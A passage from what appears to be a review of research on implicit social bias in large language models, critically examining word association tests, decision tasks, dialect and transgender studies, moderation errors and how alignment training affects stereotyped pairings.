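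They ran 33,600 prompts on the same eight models and obtained 26,529 decisions, which fitted the stereotypes significantly more than half the time (t = 36.25). That t-value puts the average about 0.22 standard deviations above 0.5, roughly half the corresponding figure for word associations. It also implies that about 61% of decisions fitted the stereotype, whereas the shares in the four sets of prompts were between 62% and 65%. The article does not explain this small difference.

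As with the word pairings, Bai and colleagues report bias in 19 of the 21 stereotypes, this time all except Buddhism and body weight. The bias on sexuality again favoured gay people.

The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts. Refusals were most common for guilt and weapons, and came mostly from Claude 3 Opus and the smallest Llama 2 model. With the first set of prompts, Claude 3 Opus has no decision score for "black" and "white", skin tone or guilt, topics on which its word pairings were almost perfectly stereotyped. The published averages cover only the decisions that models made, so they overstate how often a user would receive a stereotyped recommendation. Some are also imprecise. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 0.75 on Islam, with a confidence interval from 0.26 to 1.24, which extends well past the highest possible score and suggests that the model gave few answers.

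### Linking the two tests in one prompt

To test whether pairings go with decisions, a researcher needs both results from the same source. Psychologists give one person both tasks. As a substitute for a person, Bai and colleagues used a single prompt in which GPT-4 first paired the words, then wrote the profiles and then made the decision. They analysed 617 such answers with logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with another variable. The fitted equation is

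log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.457 + 0.986 × association score

Here p is the probability of a stereotyped decision, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Because the equation uses logarithms, each additional point on the association score multiplies the odds by e^0.986, or 2.68. If the probability of a stereotyped decision is 50%, the odds are 1. A score one point higher raises the odds to 2.68 and the probability to 2.68 / 3.68, about 73%. The 2.68 figure applies to the odds, although the article describes it as an increase in the "chance".

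The constant in the equation, 0.457, implies that GPT-4 still made a stereotyped decision about 61% of the time after an evenly balanced set of word pairings, which scores 0. After a perfectly stereotyped set, the figure was about 81%. A low association score therefore does not guarantee neutral decisions.

Bai and colleagues report a correlation of .35 between association scores and decisions across individual prompts, and .65 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype. Scores from OpenAI's embedding models correlated less strongly with decisions, at .19 and .47. The researchers also repeated the analysis on 210 prompts with GPT-4's temperature at 0, the least random setting. In that analysis, each additional point of association score went with about 9 times the odds of a biased decision.

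Their check on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model gave a coefficient of about 0.95, very close to the original for GPT-4. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 133 usable answers. Its confidence interval ranges from almost no increase in the odds (a factor of 1.1) to a sixfold increase. Embedding scores from the model's last layer did not predict its decisions.

### Whether the first answer shapes the second

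A language model bases each word on all the text before it, including its own earlier output. If GPT-4 has just written "wedding - Julia", giving Julia the wedding workshop is a natural way to continue. The combined prompt may therefore produce part of the correlation it is supposed to measure. The Llama 3 check cannot rule this out because it used the same order of tasks.

One answer in the supplement may show such an effect. The model recommends Jason to lead a project because of his "confidence and dominance" and Sandra to support it because of her "submissive and obedient qualities". The word lists for the power stereotype include "confident", "dominant", "submissive" and "obey". The supplement does not specify whether the answer came from a combined prompt. If it did, the vocabulary in the profiles probably came from the word task.

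Bai and colleagues defend the combined prompt by arguing that the correlation concerns individual differences, so each association score needs a matching decision. That is a reason to pair the results, but it does not remove the first answer's influence on the decision. Researchers could reverse the order of the tasks, or insert pairings that the model did not choose, and see whether the decisions change.

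The main evaluation ran the two tests separately, so it allows a rough check. The table covers ten of the 21 stereotypes and averages GPT-4's results over the four sets of prompts.

| Test | Association score (0 = neutral) | Stereotyped decisions (0.5 = neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| dark / light skin | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| disabled / abled | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| "black" / "white", pleasantness | 0.96 | 0.72 |
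| old / young | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "black" / "white", weapons | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| women / men, family and career | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| fat / thin | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Hispanic / European names | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| African American / European American names | -0.01 | 0.76 |
| Asian / European names | -0.09 | 0.73 |

Across all 21 stereotypes, the correlation between the two columns is practically zero (-.01), compared with .65 in the combined prompts. In the smaller pilot it is .10. Random variation is unlikely to explain the lack of correlation, since each average in the table covers up to 200 answers.

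Much of the discrepancy comes from the four tests on ethnic names, where GPT-4 had low association scores but often made stereotyped decisions. In these tests, the word task pairs surnames with pleasant and unpleasant words, while the decision task is about jobs. In the main evaluation, the decision prompts also identified applicants by their accent instead of their name. Without these four tests, the correlation rises to .31, although a correlation of that size could easily occur by chance with 17 stereotypes.

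Mismatched content between the two tasks cannot explain all the failures. The skin tone and disability tests use the same words in both tasks, yet GPT-4's pairings were almost perfectly stereotyped while its decisions were close to even. On body weight, it tended to pair "fat" with unpleasant words but usually recommended the fat actress for the film with the pleasant theme.

These averages do not rule out that, within a single stereotype, runs with more stereotyped pairings lead to more stereotyped decisions. But a developer who used the association scores to choose which of GPT-4's decisions to examine first would have wrongly put skin tone and disability ahead of hiring.

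### What the decisions measure

Bai and colleagues concede that the decision test mirrors the word test and that this may limit its relevance to real decisions. They also see an advantage in the similarity, because mismatched measures had often weakened earlier comparisons.

The argument is reasonable, but the 11 decisions that reuse the attribute words are very similar to the word-pairing task. Having a Black child draw "painful" and a White child draw "joyful" is close to pairing the words again inside a story. A correlation between these tasks mainly shows that the model answers similar questions similarly. The hiring decisions are closer to what an employer might ask, and the association scores for names failed to predict them.

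The scoring of the hiring decisions is debatable too. In one version, the lower-status jobs include programmer and data analyst, while the higher-status ones include sales representative. A model that recommends an Asian applicant for a programming job and a White applicant for a sales job is therefore scored as discriminating. The researchers justify this with research on mixed stereotypes, which shows that people can praise a group for its competence and still keep it out of leadership. But the scoring may have contributed to the result for Asian applicants, whose average of 0.82 across all eight models was the highest of the 21.

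The test is also limited because the model invents the people it judges. In one answer, it recommends Daniel for the workshop on "professional" because of his "extensive experience in a corporate environment", and Julia for the one on "home" because she knows about home management. The recommendations are sensible given those profiles, but the profiles the model wrote are stereotyped. This is still bias, and it would matter in software that writes stories or job advertisements. In hiring, however, applicants supply the facts, and the test does not show how the model would choose between two equally qualified people.

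As with the human IAT, even a clean correlation would not show that associations cause decisions. An experiment that changed the associations and then measured decisions would be more informative. Bai and colleagues' instruction to treat people equally could have been used for this, but they report its effect only on the word pairings.

### Asking about one person at a time

Psychologists have found that people show more bias when they compare two candidates than when they assess each one separately. To see whether this holds for GPT-4, Bai and colleagues had it write a profile of just one person and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether Julia should lead the career workshop. In the test on science, GPT-4 said yes for 91% of women. Bai and colleagues consider this a marked improvement over the two-person version, where GPT-4 usually assigned women the humanities course.

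The 91% figure alone is misleading about how GPT-4 treated men and women. Bai and colleagues show that the model agreed to a man studying science only 18% of the time, and to a man studying humanities only 5% of the time. It therefore favoured women for both subjects, which is hard to interpret as either fairness or the usual stereotype.

The table gives the average share of yes answers across all 21 stereotypes. The "unfavourable" option is the one the stereotype assigns to the marginalised group.

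| Person | Favourable option | Unfavourable option |
|---|---|---|
| from the marginalised group | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| from the other group | 0.93 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 almost always approved the favourable option, regardless of the person's group. But it approved the unfavourable option much more often for someone from the marginalised group. It always approved a disabled volunteer for a workshop on an unpleasant topic and never approved a non-disabled one. It approved the unfavourable option for an old manager every time, compared with 13% of the time for a young one. In the drawing competition, it approved the unpleasant word for 62% of the Black children and 13% of the White ones.

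In the hiring tests, by contrast, the bias almost disappeared. GPT-4 answered yes at least 92% of the time for every combination of applicant and job. Asking about one person therefore removed most of the visible bias in some areas but left a lot in others.

The question format explains part of the difference. With separate questions, a model can approve both applicants for both jobs. When it must give one job to each, even a slight preference determines the answer, and if that preference is consistent, the score is near 1. The relative score therefore shows how consistently a model leans one way, but not how strongly. Some real decisions also force a choice, such as which of two applicants to interview, while others, such as whether someone qualifies for a loan, are closer to the separate questions.

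Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have strengthened relative biases, because it often uses human judgements of which of two answers is better. They did not test this, and comparing two answers is rather different from comparing two people.

### German dialects and simulated hiring

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) applied both tests to dialect speakers, a group the original study had not covered. More than 40% of people in Germany speak a regional dialect. Research on human attitudes has found that people tend to see dialect speakers as rural, less educated, careless, closed-minded and temperamental, but also as friendly. The researchers tested these six traits on nine open models and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

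Each prompt described two writers, one of standard German and one of a dialect such as Bavarian or Low German. In one condition, the prompt only named the dialect. In the other, it showed the same passage in dialect and in standard German, without labels. The passages came from 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations.

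In the association task, the model assigned ten adjectives, five describing a trait and five its opposite, to the two writers. In the decision task, it invented a profile for each writer and made a recommendation. For the trait "uneducated", the prompt described two job seekers at a career fair where one stall was hiring psychiatrists and the other farmworkers. Other prompts were about homes in the city or the countryside, or study strategies for an exam. The researchers gave the tasks in separate prompts so the first answer could not influence the second.

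The ten models, six traits and two conditions gave 120 combinations for each task. In this study, decision scores also run from -1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. The average score differed significantly from zero in all but seven combinations for associations and all but three for decisions. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 for "uneducated" when the prompt named the dialect and 1.00 when it showed a passage, so it paired almost all the adjectives for that trait with the dialect writer. On decisions about the same trait, it scored 0.91 with passages, so about 95% of its recommendations followed the stereotype.

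Friendliness is the exception, because most of the significant association scores pointed in the opposite direction from the decisions. In the association task, 14 of the 20 results for this trait were significant, and in nine of those the model linked the dialect writer with *unfriendly* adjectives, contrary to the human stereotype. In the decision task, which included choices such as matching the writers with a "chatty" or a "distant" new co-worker, the models generally treated the dialect writer as the friendlier person. One explanation is that the adjectives brought out a general bias against dialect, while the practical scenario brought out the more specific stereotype that dialect speakers are friendly.

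For the other traits, Bui and colleagues show that associations and decisions are biased in the same direction on average. This is weaker than showing that one predicts the other, because nearly every model was biased in both tasks. Their comparison of model sizes gives some indirect support for a link. Within the same family, the larger model was more biased in 32 of 39 significant comparisons for associations and in 39 of 40 for decisions, so both biases tended to increase with size. In the study by Bai and colleagues, only the association scores did.

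Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing it. This was true of 70% of the significant differences for associations and 88% for decisions. This result contradicts the idea that alignment training mainly suppresses bias when a prompt names the group. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race and gender but paid little attention to dialects.

The researchers also tested whether the models were simply treating dialect as bad spelling. They distorted about half the words in the standard German passages with errors or random substitutions, then repeated the association task. Every model showed more bias against dialect than against the distorted passages, except on friendliness.

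As in the original test, the models had to invent the facts on which they based their decisions. Most models described writers of standard German with words such as "researcher", "professor" and "Dr.", while the profiles of dialect writers often mentioned linguists or the dialect itself. The career fair therefore shows what a model assumes about people when it has no information about their qualifications, but not whether the bias would persist if the model were given a real CV.

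### Medical appointments for transgender patients

Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, gave seven models a decision task. Each model acted as a scheduling agent and chose which of two patients would get a single appointment. One patient was transgender and the other cisgender, meaning that their gender identity matches their sex assigned at birth. The prompt stated each patient's name, age, sex assigned at birth and gender identity.

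The researchers drew 100 pairs from a list of 100 fictitious patients and presented each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the name listed first would not affect the result. They did this for eight kinds of appointment, in English and Spanish. When asked directly, all the models answered that both patients should be treated equally.

The models' choices differed by type of appointment. Both OpenAI models and both Gemini models gave transgender patients significantly more appointments for HIV tests, tests for other sexually transmitted infections, and mental health care. Most models preferred cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care, though Grok 3 mini was an exception. They also preferred cisgender patients for prostate examinations, although Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was close to even.

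The same models usually paired "transgender" with negative words, but that association cannot explain why a transgender patient was first in line at one clinic and last at another. A general tendency to favour or disfavour a group would affect all the decisions in the same direction. The choices depend on more specific associations, such as those between transgender people and HIV or between gynaecology and cisgender women, which the word lists did not measure. A test would have to cover each medical field to predict these choices, and it would be simpler to test the decisions directly.

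Hirsch and colleagues interpret the pattern as a confusion between how common a need is in a group and how urgent it is for a particular patient. Most gynaecology patients are cisgender women, but a transgender man may need the same care just as much. Llama 3 70B passed over a transgender patient for an ultrasound, and its explanation relied on the assumption that gender-affirming treatment had made the examination unnecessary. The researchers note that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

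They also tried two changes to the prompt. Asking for an explanation often reduced the preference for cisgender patients in gynaecology and prostate care, but it had little effect in infection testing and increased the preference for transgender patients in mental health. Adding symptoms of equal urgency for both patients reduced the biases but did not eliminate them. That reduction supports the concern about invented profiles, because a decision test with too little relevant information can exaggerate the bias a model would show in practice.

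### Associations and moderation errors

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, studied false alarms in online comment moderation, in which a model flags a harmless comment as toxic. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, flagged "Yes you are." Offensive words explain only some of these errors, since about half of the comments GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained none.

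The researchers did not use word pairing, because it requires them to choose the groups and attributes in advance. They asked the model who had probably written a comment and in what situation, then measured which topics its answer had added. The calculation has three parts:

1. Compute how similar a topic, such as politics, is to the original comment and to the imagined scenario, using the cosine between their vectors.
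2. Take the share of comments for which the scenario is closer to the topic, and subtract the share for which the original comment is closer. This is the amplification index, which runs from -1 to 1.
3. Subtract the index for comments that the model correctly passed from the index for its false alarms.

If a model's scenarios moved closer to politics for 70% of its false alarms and further away for 30%, the index would be 0.40. If the index for correctly passed comments were 0.10, the difference would be 0.30, and politics would be more strongly associated with false alarms than with correctly passed comments.

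For GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the differences were large for debate, conspiracy and politics. They were much smaller for racial topics, and close to zero for the topic of Black people in all three models.

These differences could come from the comments themselves, since the ones a model flags may sound more like political arguments. Wang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, saying the comment came from a discussion about a certain topic. The table shows how much each topic changed the rate of false alarms, in percentage points, compared with a neutral introduction.

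| Topic in the introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| politics | +0.26 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| workplace | +0.14 | +0.36 | -0.54 |
| Democrats | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
| Republicans | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |

Because the comments were identical in every condition, the introduction must have caused the changes. Mentioning politics led to more false alarms than mentioning a workplace in all three models, and mentioning Republicans led to more than mentioning Democrats. This is better evidence that a topic can influence a decision than any of the correlations between word pairings and recommendations. But the effect is small. The largest change is about 12 extra false alarms per 1,000 harmless comments.

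The strength of a model's associations also poorly predicted the size of this effect. GPT-4 Turbo had some of the strongest associations between political topics and false alarms, but the introductions changed its decisions the least. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the most balanced associations, yet the introduction about Republicans affected it most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-4 Turbo made fewer false alarms overall, which left less room for an increase. The experiment also had no introductions about race or gender, so it cannot show whether the stereotypes in the word association test affect moderation.

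## 2024 to 2026: other models, languages and groups, and explanations of the gap

The first evidence that chat models reject stereotypes when asked directly but reproduce them when pairing words came from English-language tests of eight models from 2023 and early 2024. Researchers have since repeated the LLM Word Association Test on newer models, in other languages and with other groups, and nearly always found stereotyped pairings again. It is less clear why these pairings survive the training that removes stereotyped answers to direct questions. The explanation with the most experimental support so far covers only the words "black" and "white".

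### Larger and newer models

In *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, Divyanshu Kumar and three colleagues at Enkrypt AI applied the word association test and the decision test to more than 50 models. They report that some models in Meta's Llama series and OpenAI's GPT series were more biased than their predecessors. Enkrypt AI sells safety and security tools for AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra safeguards, but academic studies have also found higher scores in some larger models.

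*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models by having them pair Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names. Straattaal ("street language") is a youth variety of Dutch with many words from the languages of migrant communities. All seven models showed a significant tendency to pair Straattaal with names linked to a migration background. The effect was very small in Qwen3-30B and strongest in larger and newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from late 2025.

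Some of this association probably reflects real-world knowledge. Young people from migrant families helped to create Straattaal, so the pairing is partly accurate, as is the association between "nurse" and women in word embeddings. A model also has to know the Straattaal words to make the association, which may be one reason larger models score higher.

The scores rose further when the prompt named the two language varieties and the ethnic background of the names, coming close to the maximum of 1 in the larger models. Bui and colleagues had similarly found that naming a German dialect usually produced more bias than showing a passage written in it. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models make stereotyped pairings only when they fail to detect that a task is about social groups.

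### GPT-4 in five languages

Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a direct and an indirect test in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish, translating the prompts with DeepL. The direct test used the first 100 BBQ questions on each of five topics. The indirect test was the LLM Word Association Test, with 20 of the original 21 stereotypes and 50 prompts for each.

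The results of the two tests differed most for age. In the BBQ questions, age was the least biased topic, and in questions without enough information to answer, the scores for Chinese (-0.02) and Arabic (-0.10) were slightly against the stereotype. In the word pairings, age had the highest scores, above 0.75 in every language and almost 1 in Arabic. Race scores were above 0.4 in every language, while gender and religion scores were generally lower, and below 0.1 in French.

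The detailed results for race look much like those of Bai and colleagues. In all five languages, tests with colour words gave high scores and tests with ethnic surnames gave scores near zero. The ranking of topics is therefore somewhat arbitrary, because the age score comes from a single test while the race score averages eight, including the surname tests that lower it.

The direct scores have a more serious problem. For BBQ questions that do contain the answer, Liang and Mahmoud calculated

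score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that choose a person) − 1

GPT-4 answered 97% of these questions about nationality correctly in Arabic, yet its bias score was at least 0.50, which means that at least three quarters of its answers fitted the stereotype. If the stereotyped answer had been correct in half the questions, a model with 97% accuracy could not have scored above 0.06. The sample must have contained far more questions where the stereotyped answer was correct than questions where it was wrong. A high score therefore partly reflects which questions came first in the data set.

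The study provides stronger evidence that stereotyped pairings carry over to other languages than it does for the size of the gap in each language. Even the differences between languages are uncertain, because machine translation can change the meaning or tone of a single word, and a word list provides no context to correct the error.

### "Cisgender" and "transgender"

Hirsch and colleagues also gave a word association test in English and Spanish to the seven models from their study of medical appointments: two GPT-4o models, two Gemini 2.0 models, two Grok 3 models and Llama 3 70B. The labels in the test were "cisgender" and "transgender".

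The researchers worked with transgender people to list common prejudices and derived eight categories of words from the list: emotions, morality, risk, veracity, appearance, knowledge, legality and crime, and life outcomes. Each category had 15 positive and 15 negative words. Each prompt contained five of each, and the researchers ran 50 prompts per category, choosing at random among the three original templates. They used the original formula, so a score of 1 means a model paired every negative word with "transgender" and every positive word with "cisgender".

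Most scores were positive in both languages, and the bias was most consistent for appearance, risk and veracity. The models tended to pair "transgender" with words such as "unattractive", "danger" or "deceit". When the researchers asked whether it is appropriate to attribute positive traits to cisgender people and negative ones to transgender people, every model that answered rejected the idea.

That question is a rather weak direct test, because it asks what is appropriate and so almost reveals the expected answer. A model could answer it correctly and still give biased answers to BBQ questions about transgender people. Some of the word lists are also ambiguous. The risk category includes "assault", "harassment" and "suicide", which texts may associate with transgender people because they are often victims of violence and discrimination. A model that has learned this fact would score as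 prejudiced. This explanation is less plausible for "deceit" or "unattractive".

The labels make it clear that the task is about transgender people. The models reject prejudice when asked about it directly, but recognising the group was not enough to prevent negative pairings.

### Letting the model produce its own associations

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) uses free associations instead of words chosen by the researcher. It starts from an existing data set in which people saw a cue word and named the first three words that came to mind. The data set covers about 12,000 cue words, each shown 100 times. A parallel data set contains answers to the same cues from the models Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku.

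The researchers turned each data set into a network in which every word is a point and the links between words are stronger the more often one was given in response to the other. They measured how strongly two words are associated by simulating how activation spreads from one to the other:

1. Give all the activation to one word, such as "woman".
2. Let the word keep half and pass the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links.
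3. Repeat this for every activated word over a fixed number of rounds.
4. Record how much activation has reached the target word, such as "doctor".

Suppose "woman" starts with 100 units and has links of strength 30 to "mother", 15 to "nurse" and 5 to "doctor". After one round, "woman" keeps 50 units and "doctor" receives 5. If "man" has links of strength 30 to "father", 10 to "strong" and 10 to "doctor", then "doctor" receives 10 units from "man". Later rounds add indirect connections, such as those through "nurse" and "hospital", so the method can detect an association between two words even if nobody named one in response to the other.

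To test for gender stereotypes, Abramski and colleagues activated five pairs of words, such as "woman" and "man", and compared the activation of 25 adjectives stereotypically associated with women and 25 associated with men. All four networks contained gender stereotypes, which were strongest overall in the human network and weakest in Mistral's. Because people and models did the same task, this comparison is more meaningful than one between IAT results and association scores. It does not support Bai and colleagues' suggestion that models associate groups with stereotypes more extremely than people do, although it does not include GPT-4, the model they had in mind.

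Results on the other topics varied more. "African" had more negative associations than other ethnic labels in people and in all three models. "Muslim" had negative associations in people, but in Mistral and Llama 3 its associations were even more positive than those of "Christian". People showed almost no preference between sexual orientations, but all three models showed one, often in favour of gay and lesbian people. Abramski and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected some biases. The original word association study also found a slight preference for "gay" over "straight", but more negative pairings for Islam than for Christianity. The two studies used different models and words, so the difference may not come from the method.

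The results on political parties are much less reliable, because they depend on how the researchers scaled the activation values. With one common scaling method, people associated every emotion, including joy and sadness, more strongly with Republicans. With another, they associated joy with Democrats and sadness with Republicans. The researchers chose the second because it agreed better with a theory of emotions, so that agreement is not evidence that the measurement is right.

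Free associations show that a model can produce gender stereotypes without being forced to choose between two groups. But the method cannot easily test "black" and "white", because each word is a single node in the network that combines the colour and the racial group. The main attempt to explain why direct and indirect tests disagree also centres on these two meanings.

### The same model before and after alignment training

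In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested how alignment training affects word pairings. Xuechunzi Bai, who led the original word association study, is a co-author. The team compared two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, a base model trained only to predict text and a model that had also gone through alignment training. Both started from the same general training, so any difference between them must come from what Meta did afterwards.

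The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in matched direct and indirect versions. An indirect prompt contains two words, such as "grenade" and "walkman", and tells the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. A direct prompt asks whether, or how strongly, the model agrees that black is more related to one and white to the other. The prompts cover unpleasant adjectives, guilt and weapons. The table gives the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative word.

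| Llama 3 70B | Direct statements (0% = no bias) | Word pairings (50% = no bias) |
|---|---|---|
| base model | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| aligned model | 8.1% | 91.4% |

The neutral values differ because a model can reject both a statement and its reverse, but it must pair the two words one way or the other. Alignment training greatly reduced the bias in direct answers but increased it in pairings, so the bias in pairings is not just left over from before that training.

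Part of the increase may come from better instruction-following. Base models follow instructions poorly, and 49.6% is about what random answers to the direct statements would produce. If some of the base model's pairings were also random, they would hide an existing preference for pairing "black" with negative words. Alignment training could then have raised the figure by teaching the model to do the task consistently.

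When Sun and colleagues told the aligned model to treat "black" and "white" purely as colours, 93.6% of its pairings were stereotyped, almost the same as without the instruction. When they used first names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure fell to 38.5%. The researchers treat this as a reduction in bias, but it is significantly below 50%. The model may have favoured the Black names, or some of its answers may have been refusals, which would also lower the figure.

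The model paired "black" with guilt and weapons even when the prompt said the words were colours, which weakens the argument that these pairings point to a racial stereotype. The average over three equally weighted topics was 93.6%, so none of them can be below about 81%. Racial associations may still have influenced the model despite the instruction, but the pairings alone cannot show this.

Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if people could plausibly understand it as racial, regardless of how the model interprets it. This definition is reasonable if the concern is how a list of words affects its readers, but it is less helpful for predicting how the model will treat a Black applicant, since the aligned model's pairings were very different when it was given names.

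### Race or colour inside the model

To find out how a model interprets the two words, Sun and colleagues used a technique called activation patching on the smaller Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters. It involves taking the vector that represents a word in one prompt and inserting it into another:

1. Give the model a pairing prompt and save its vectors for "black" and "white" at each layer.
2. Ask the model whether a placeholder word refers to race or colour, and record the probability of each answer.
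3. Repeat the question with a saved vector in place of the placeholder's own.
4. Take the change in the probability of "color", subtract the change in the probability of "race", and average the result over the layers.

Sun and colleagues' race-blind score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race". If the inserted vector raises the probability of "color" from 0.40 to 0.50 and lowers that of "race" from 0.40 to 0.31, the score is 0.10 − (−0.09) = 0.19. A positive score means the vector is closer to colour, and a negative score means it is closer to race.

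| Words in the original prompt | Aligned, pairing | Aligned, direct | Base, pairing | Base, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | -0.022 | -0.051 |
| "black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | -0.022 | -0.030 |
| Black and White first names | -0.345 | -0.334 | -0.038 | -0.042 |

In the aligned model, "black" and "white" in a pairing prompt scored almost exactly the same whether or not the prompt described them as colours. The scores also followed a very similar pattern across layers (r = .944). In direct statements, the racial and colour meanings were about equally strong. Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model overlooks race when the context is ambiguous, so its safeguards from alignment training do not take effect.

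The evidence that alignment training caused this is weaker. Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's scores near zero as awareness of both meanings. But the base model also scored near zero for names and for words explicitly described as colours, where only one meaning makes sense. It may have been bad at the multiple-choice question, in which case its scores are weak evidence of how it interpreted "black" and "white".

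The researchers also used a technique called SelfIE, in which the 70-billion-parameter models described their own vectors in words. Some of the resulting phrases concerned colour ("black or white ink") and others race ("I'm black and I'm proud"). For pairing prompts, the base model produced an average of 96 phrases about race and the aligned model 25. For direct statements, the averages were 130 and 52. This supports the idea that race becomes less prominent after alignment training. But because the aligned model wrote the phrases itself, the number would also fall if training had made it less likely to write about race, even if its vectors still represented race just as strongly.

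### Making the model treat the words as race

If the biased pairings occur because the model doesn't represent race, making it do so should reduce them. Sun and colleagues tested this on the aligned 8-billion-parameter model in two ways. First, they saved the vectors for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the pairing prompts. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2% on average, with drops from 90% to 57.5% for weapons, from 100% to 75% for unpleasant adjectives, and from 100% to 82.5% for guilt.

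The change worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32. This is consistent with the model determining a meaning early and using it in later steps. But replacing a word's vectors could disturb the answer whatever the new vectors mean, so a comparison with unrelated vectors would make the result more convincing.

In the second experiment, the researchers further trained the model's early layers, late layers or all layers on 431 examples written by GPT-4o. Each example contained an ambiguous sentence about black and white and a reply that treated the words as racial terms. The table gives the percentage of biased answers on three tests, and how often the model failed to give a clear answer.

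| Aligned Llama 3 8B | Pairings | Direct statements | BBQ | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before further training | 97.3 | 61.1 | 46.5 | 0.7 |
| early layers trained | 42.3 | 11.5 | 26.4 | 3.7 |
| late layers trained | 58.7 | 15.1 | 40.7 | 17.4 |
| all layers trained | 42.4 | 0.5 | 31.1 | 16.8 |

Training the early layers brought the pairings close to an even split and also reduced bias in direct answers, and the model left few questions unanswered. The near-perfect 0.5% after training all layers is less impressive because that model often avoided answering.

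These reductions are larger than those from inserting vectors but harder to interpret. One training reply states that Black and White employees often experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias. Such examples teach a model about discrimination as well as the meaning of "black" and "white", and either could have made its answers less biased. The first experiment better isolates the change of meaning, and it left 71.2% of pairings stereotyped.

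These experiments are also hard to apply to the gap between direct and indirect tests, because the researchers carried out the activation patching and both interventions on the smaller model. That model hardly had such a gap, since it gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct statements. The researchers showed that a racial reading of the words can reduce stereotyped pairings, but not that the lack of such a reading explains the behaviour of the 70-billion-parameter model, which did have a gap.

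### How far the explanation reaches

Most of the labels in word association tests are less ambiguous than "black" and "white". GPT-4 paired "disabled" with unpleasant words almost every time, and the word has no obvious harmless second meaning that would explain this. The same applies to "transgender". In the Dutch study, naming the groups made the pairings more stereotyped, whereas Sun and colleagues found fewer stereotyped pairings once the labels clearly referred to race.

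A broader version of their explanation may still apply to such cases, since a model can recognise a group without recognising that a pairing task could be unfair to that group. Bai and colleagues lowered GPT-4's scores by telling it to treat people equally. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model reason before answering also reduces some biases. Both results suggest that models have some ability to avoid stereotyped pairings but do not use it when given the plain prompt.

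Sun and colleagues propose extending their method to gender and occupations. They caution against generalising from two words and one family of models.

### Other explanations for the gap

A simpler explanation is that alignment training suppresses biased statements but leaves the underlying associations in place. In their survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) compare this to people who follow social norms against open prejudice but remain prejudiced. Sun and colleagues' comparison of a model before and after alignment training is a fairly direct test of this explanation. The direct answers improved and the pairings did not, as the explanation predicts. It does not predict the rise in stereotyped pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%, although better instruction-following could account for some of that.

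Bai and colleagues suggested that larger models retain more of their associations after alignment training, but the evidence on size is mixed. Larger models scored higher in the Llama 2 Chat family, in most comparisons in the German dialect study, and in the Dutch study. But in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the aligned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 made stereotyped pairings 97.3% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Even a consistent increase with size would not show that larger models retain more of their associations after alignment, because they may have learned stronger ones before it. To separate the two possibilities, researchers would have to test base and aligned models of several sizes.

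*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that aligning models with human preferences may spread bias, because the raters whose preferences guide the training have implicit biases. This could explain why alignment training made pairings more stereotyped, but the explanations based on colour and on better instruction-following also fit that result. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on judgements from raters with different levels of bias, then compare the copies' pairings.

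Bai and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons between answers strengthens relative biases, but this also remains untested. Lin and Li note that relative questions reveal implicit bias better than absolute ones, but that research was on people, who have had no such training. Comparing the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 would not isolate the effect of the comparisons, because Meta's alignment training combined them with examples of good answers. Researchers would need two copies of a base model, one trained only on examples and the other also on comparisons. If the suggestion is right, the second copy should make more stereotyped choices between two people without judging either more harshly when asked about each alone.

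## 2025 and 2026: reasoning models, and tests that restore the two-block design

The chat models in the original word association study wrote their pairings straight away. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If models are somewhat able to avoid stereotyped pairings but don't do so when given a plain prompt, reasoning first might help.

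The length of a model's reasoning also gives researchers a new measure. They can restore the two blocks of the human IAT by setting each kind of pairing as a rule, then compare how much reasoning the model writes under each rule.

### Word pairing with and without reasoning

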